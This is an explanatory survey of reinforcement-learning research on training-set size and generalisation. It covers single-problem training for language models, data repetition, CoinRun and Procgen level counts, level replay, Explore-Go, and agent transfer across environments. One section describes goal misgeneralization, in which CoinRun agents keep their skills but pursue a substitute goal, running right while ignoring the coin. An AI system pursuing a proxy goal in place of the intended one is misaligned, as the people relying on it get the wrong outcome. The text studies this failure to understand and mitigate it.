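A model could instead pose entirely new problems, but these would have no answer key. One substitute is to treat the model's most common answer as correct. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) tried this on existing questions with their answers hidden. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 62.1% on MATH500, but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The most common answer is a usable key only where the model is already fairly good, because on subjects where the model does poorly, that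 answer is usually wrong and training reinforces the mistake.

Programs that generate puzzles avoid this difficulty because they can also check the answers. *Rufus-Air* uses 134 of them, covering 15 kinds of reasoning, alongside mathematics and science problems. A trainer can also match the puzzles to the model's ability, for example by starting with small number grids and enlarging them whenever the model's success rate passes some threshold. This works like a reverse curriculum, except that the whole problem grows instead of the start moving backward through one solution. A generator never runs out of problems, but grids of many different sizes may all require the same strategy.

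### Training on a single problem

Reinforcement learning does not always need a varied list of problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that training on one problem can work almost as well as training on more than a thousand. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses to each copy, so the model answered the same prompt 1,024 times per step.

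One of the paper's best training examples is a fairly easy algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B usually gets everything right up to the last step, which is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The answer key gives 12.8, though 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, 58% of the model's answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and only 6% were 12.8.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on this problem or on the set of 1,209 from which it came:

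| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

A second problem, on geometry, brought the first model to 35.7%, and the two problems together brought it to 36.6%, slightly more than the full set. The sail problem alone gave 87% to 95% of the full set's gain on the two models specialised in mathematics, and about 60% to 65% on the other three. Wang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best average on the same six benchmarks, which inflates all the trained scores.

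Accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but the benchmark average rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. An entropy bonus helps explain how learning could continue. It makes the model occasionally answer incorrectly, and one incorrect answer in a group of eight has an advantage of about −2.6, so the group again provides a training signal. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million responses, the model's answers to the sail problem turned into multilingual nonsense with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to other problems stayed readable and accurate.

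### What one problem can teach

Much of the gain came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, only 60% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses on MATH500 put the final answer in the required box, and up to 40% ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues trained the model on the sail problem with a reward for any answer the verifier could read, right or wrong. The six-benchmark average rose to 29.2%, a gain two thirds as large as the one from rewarding correct answers. The same reward on all 1,209 problems gave 28.7%. Formatting can be learned from one problem as well as from a thousand, so it is less surprising that the two training sets gave such similar results.

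The remaining six points or so depend on the problem. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to its last step, the cube root alone, the average was only 30.0%. They think the full problem calls for a wider range of reasoning and so leaves more to explore. They also found that showing the 7-billion-parameter model the sail problem with a worked solution, without any training, raised its average from 22.4% to 37.4%, so the model evidently had most of the ability already.

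*Mirage or Method?* repeated the experiment on other models and subjects. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on one selected problem raised accuracy on MATH500 from 40.8% to 65.2%, compared with 71.0% for the full training set. Randomly chosen problems gave 58.7% and 63.0%, so selection made only a modest difference. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on one selected problem lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 30.3%, while the full set raised it to 38.6%.

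The gap was widest on SynLogic, where training on the full set raised Qwen's accuracy from 1.5% to 42.6%, while training on one selected puzzle lowered it to 0.8%. That puzzle was a poor test because the model never solved it at the start and so got no signal to learn from. *Mirage or Method?* therefore also used puzzles that the model solved in one or five of sixteen attempts. The model quickly learned these and got better at other puzzles of the same type, but not at other types.

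Qwen's familiarity with common benchmarks may exaggerate results like these. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 40% of the time. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B improved greatly even when training rewarded wrong answers, while a Llama and an OLMo model did not, and attributes the difference to memorised test answers. *Mirage or Method?* disagrees that memorisation is the main cause. Training on one example also helped both Qwen and Llama on puzzles about invented arithmetic operations, and neither model could complete those questions from memory. The paper argues that the gains depend on whether the model is already good at the kind of task.

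*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the idea to a synthetic problem designed to combine skills from several subjects. It reports that training on this problem gives better results across reasoning benchmarks than training on larger datasets.

These results show that a model doesn't always need many prompts to become more accurate. They are weaker evidence about exploration, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with one response or an average over eight. Their scores don't show whether the model could still find rarer solutions in hundreds of attempts. They also note that the method saves no computation.

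### How many problems, and how many passes

For training sets of between one problem and many thousands, the trade-off is between adding new problems and repeating old ones. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this by dividing their mathematics problems into smaller subsets with the same mix of difficulties and repeating each subset until the total amount of training was the same. If the total were 50,000 problems, counting repeats, 25 passes would mean 2,000 different problems and 100 passes would mean 500.

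In Tan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on held-out problems did not drop significantly with up to 25 passes over the same problems, but the model clearly overfitted at 100. They ran each configuration three times, so this result is more reliable than most of the evidence on prompt counts. Repetition does less harm here than one might expect because the model writes new responses on every pass and only the prompts repeat. But *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repetition helped even when the solutions were repeated too. For a fixed number of updates, training repeatedly on a small set of written solutions worked better than making fewer passes over a larger set.

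Tan and colleagues use "overfitting" to mean lower accuracy on new problems, while Wang and colleagues use it for the nonsense that appeared in responses to the training problem while accuracy elsewhere held up. This difference helps explain why overfitting at 100 passes seems to contradict the single-problem runs, in which the model saw one prompt many thousands of times. The entropy bonus in those runs may also have delayed the damage.

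The best number of passes can also be much lower. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) trained on 8,000 medium-difficulty problems and got its best average after the second of three passes.

Average accuracy can miss the effects of training on a narrow set of problems. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, the model trained on 616 similar problems matched the full-set model's accuracy but had a lower pass@64. The paper also found that entropy fell more on prompts from the training subject than on prompts from other subjects. Training on a small set of similar problems can therefore make a model reliable while removing some of its less common solutions.

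Training on more problems of the same kind may not help with other kinds. Tan and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of mathematics problems, and the models improved steadily on new mathematics problems. But the models gained little in programming and science, and the larger ones got worse at a logic puzzle.

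## What a policy does from starts it never trained on

Narrow starts can slow learning, and they can also produce a policy that scores well from its training starts but badly from others. The weak transfer from mathematics to other subjects is one sign of this. The effect is clearest in games, because a program can generate thousands of levels under the same rules, and researchers can train on some and test on the rest. Every episode begins at the start of a level, so the choice of training levels determines the start states.

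### How many levels a game agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to measure how agents perform on levels they never trained on. A character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only reward. The researchers trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, always for 256 million steps. The table gives the share of levels solved by a three-layer neural network and by a deeper one.

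| Training levels | Three layers, training levels | Three layers, new levels | Deeper, training levels | Deeper, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of the new ones. They trained for as long as the agents given more levels, so extra practice on the same starts did not make up for the missing variety. The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to nearly close the gap. The smaller network still had a large gap at 4,000 levels, and its gap later narrowed partly because it did worse on the training levels.

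The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, an agent trained on 16,000 levels solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones. With 64,000 training levels, the gap was still about one percentage point.

Varying what happens within the levels also helped. With 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones or gave the agent a larger entropy bonus. Each change improved performance on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training. One likely reason is that an agent that acts more randomly reaches more states in the same levels.

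In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to 16 games, known together as Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones. In another experiment, every episode began on the same first level, moved to the next one after a success and ended at the first failure. The agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

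### When the coin moves

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so a policy that heads for the coin and one that just runs right earn the same reward from every training start. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, far more than the deeper network had needed to close its gap, and then placed the coin at random (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

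This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. To find out what goal the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent kept running right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The study suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

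Agents therefore needed not just many starts but some in which the intended goal and the substitute called for different behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about 55% of those levels, it loses only about 0.9% of the total reward.

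Agents need more variation in training in some games than in others. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in gradually larger regions around the upper right corner. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

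The substitute goal can also be a useful step towards the real one. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the main difficulty. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although it could use only half the keys.

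*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem showing why a few levels that penalise the wrong goal may not be enough to stop a policy from learning it. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels penalises the wrong goal, and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then falls at most $\alpha$ short of the best average reward. If training is only guaranteed to come within $\varepsilon$ of that best average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may produce this policy. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels made the failure much less common.

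### Replaying levels that still have something to teach

If useful levels are rare, one remedy is to train on them more often. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, do this without knowing how the levels differ. After each episode, their program scores the level by the average size of the errors in the critic's reward predictions. It then either tries a new level or replays an old one, which it draws from

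$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C.$$

$P_S$ favours levels with high scores, and $P_C$ favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. The constant $\rho$ sets the balance between them.

Prediction errors are largest on levels the agent sometimes solves. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$ and the critic predicts exactly $p$ at the start, the average error there is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, but about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.99 or 0.01. The method therefore selects levels of medium difficulty more often, much like the methods that select prompts by reward variance.

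With the settings for Procgen, the highest-scoring level gets about 90% of replays at any given moment. But its score changes each time the agent plays it, so another level can soon take its place.

With 200 training levels per game, Prioritized Level Replay raised scores on new levels by an average of 28% over uniform sampling. The effect varied widely between games, with the score rising from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but staying at 5.5 in Maze. Adding a method that alters the game's images during training increased the average gain to 76%, compared with 30% for that method alone. Prioritized Level Replay helped only when it used both $P_S$ and $P_C$.

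Choosing starts well can matter more than having a huge number of them. On a difficult set of grid mazes, an agent using the method with 6,000 levels did better on test levels than one that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion levels. During training, the method gradually moved to harder mazes, starting after about 4,000 updates.

Prioritized Level Replay only changes how often the agent sees each training level. If every level has the coin at the end, replay can't reveal the mistake. If a few levels have it elsewhere, the method would probably replay them often at first, because the agent runs past the coin and misses a reward that the critic predicted. But the critic could learn to predict this failure, and their scores would then fall even though the agent still ignored the coin.

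*Regret* does not have this weakness. It is the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the policy gets there, so it stays high until the agent collects the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse training in which an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret. They prove that if this training brings the policy's worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the policy's average reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

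Practical methods can only estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, in grid-world experiments, these methods produced less goal misgeneralization than sampling levels from a fixed distribution, but did not always prevent it. The approach also needs levels that reveal the mistake and a reward that remains correct in those levels.

### Reachable and unreachable starts

Another way to add variety is to explore at the beginning of each episode. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) propose such a method, Explore-Go, in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. They call a new start state *reachable* if some sequence of actions could lead to it from a training start, and *unreachable* otherwise.

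Four Rooms, a grid world where the agent sees the whole map and walks through doorways to a goal, illustrates the difference between reachable and unreachable starts. If a test changes only the agent's starting position, the new start is reachable, because the agent could have walked there during training. If the test moves the doorways or the goal, the new start is unreachable, because the agent can't change the map by walking.

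To succeed from reachable starts, a policy only has to learn the right action in every state it could have visited during training, so even a table with a separate entry for each state would be enough. Resets and wider exploration help directly because they provide practice in those states. To succeed from an unreachable start, the policy must apply what it learned to states it could never have visited, so more practice in the training levels can help only indirectly.

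In one small example, an agent has to reach the centre of a cross. Each of the four training levels has a different background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm, so along the shortest routes the colour always predicts the right action. PPO learned all four levels but did not reliably reach the centre when the background was white. If the agent also practises from the other arms under each colour, colour no longer predicts the action, and the policy has to use the agent's position. This makes success on a white background more likely, even though the agent never trains on one.

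Explore-Go changes how each episode begins:

1. The program draws a number of steps at random, up to a fixed maximum.
2. The agent explores for that many steps, ignoring the task's reward.
3. The state it has reached becomes the start of the training episode.
4. The main policy learns only from what happens after that point.

In Explore-Go, the agent travels to each new start itself, so it doesn't need to load saved states as Go-Explore's main version does. In Four Rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues trained on 200 maps and tested on 200 unreachable ones. Explore-Go improved test performance with two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, even with its exploration steps counted. Learning was slower, and PPO did worse on the training maps.

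An alternative that explored throughout each episode visited more of the available states and actions but did worse on the new maps. Its value estimates were also less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that a policy needs both more states and accurate value estimates in the extra ones, although they acknowledge that the experiments don't fully separate the two effects.

Explore-Go also worked in a first-person 3D maze with 4 possible goal positions in training and 14 in testing. It matched the baseline in training and did significantly better in testing. Most of these tasks involve reaching a particular place, and none is especially hard to explore.

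A language model cannot reach a new problem from its training prompts, because continuing a response never changes the prompt. It can reach partial responses to those prompts, so prefixes and restarts mostly add practice in reachable states, while new problems add starts the model could not otherwise have visited. Back-generalization is success from an unreachable start, because the original prompt comes before every state the model practised in.

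### Language models outside their training tasks

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared a wide range of models after reinforcement learning with their base models, and also trained their own models on single subjects. In both studies, the models improved substantially on tasks similar to the training data, but gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could disappear where a subject required a different pattern of reasoning.

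The results are similar for agents. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI, SearchQA (answering questions using search results) and TextCraft (making items from a game). The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

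| Training environment | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the smaller model gained about 51 points in its training environment and 3 in the others, and the larger one gained 41 and 3. But some scores fell sharply, such as the larger model's WebShop score, which dropped from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer to differences between environments in background knowledge, observations and actions.

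Transfer within an environment was much better. When the larger model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training in several environments, together or one after another, gave better overall results than training in one.

Other studies varied the number of training environments, as Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of levels. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on increasingly large collections of automatically generated reasoning tasks. Larger collections consistently gave better results on 50 kinds of task held out of training. Because one environment can already generate unlimited problems, the study concludes that the number of different environments matters more than the number of problems.

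*Agent-World* (2026) trained agents that use software tools in up to 1,978 environments. Their average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all of them. Much of the gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. Results improved sharply up to about 500 environments and more slowly after that.

Smaller collections of environments can help too. In *EnvFactory* (2026), results on unfamiliar tool-use tasks improved as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 to 85. The study combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone may not explain the improvement.

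*EnvScaler* (2026) compared training on the half of its environments most similar to the tests with training on the least similar half, and found only minor differences. This suggests that the models learned general tool-use skills. A separate experiment varied the number of environments, and the largest gain came from the first 20. That experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so it is indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

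### How far the comparison with games goes

In language model training, as in CoinRun, two policies that behave the same way from every training start get the same reward, even if they would behave differently from other starts. For example, if every training problem has a solution, a model that always gives an answer scores as well as one that would recognise an impossible problem.

The comparison is less exact for the number of levels. New CoinRun levels follow the same rules as the old ones, so they are like new mathematics problems or new shopping tasks on the same website. A new environment can have different rules, so it is more like another game. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes this distinction and argues that language agents often fail when the rules change. The Procgen experiments tested agents on new levels of the game they had trained on, while Xi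 and colleagues tested some agents in environments they had not trained in, which is harder.

Pretraining weakens the comparison further. A CoinRun agent starts with a random network and learns the game only from its training levels, whereas a language model can already do many tasks before reinforcement learning begins. The 7B model, for instance, scored 67 in BabyAI before this training. This helps explain why training on a single problem can raise a language model's accuracy on whole benchmarks, while CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels still failed a third of new ones. But a pretrained model can also lose abilities it started with, as the drop in WebShop scores shows.

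A prompt can also state the goal in words. CoinRun agents had only images and rewards, which did not distinguish the coin from the end of the level. An instruction to collect the coin would distinguish them, unless the model had learned during training to ignore it.

Pretraining also makes the tests harder to interpret. In CoinRun, researchers know exactly which levels an agent has seen, but a task held back from a language model's reinforcement learning may still have appeared in its pretraining text. Success on that task is therefore weaker evidence that the model has generalised.
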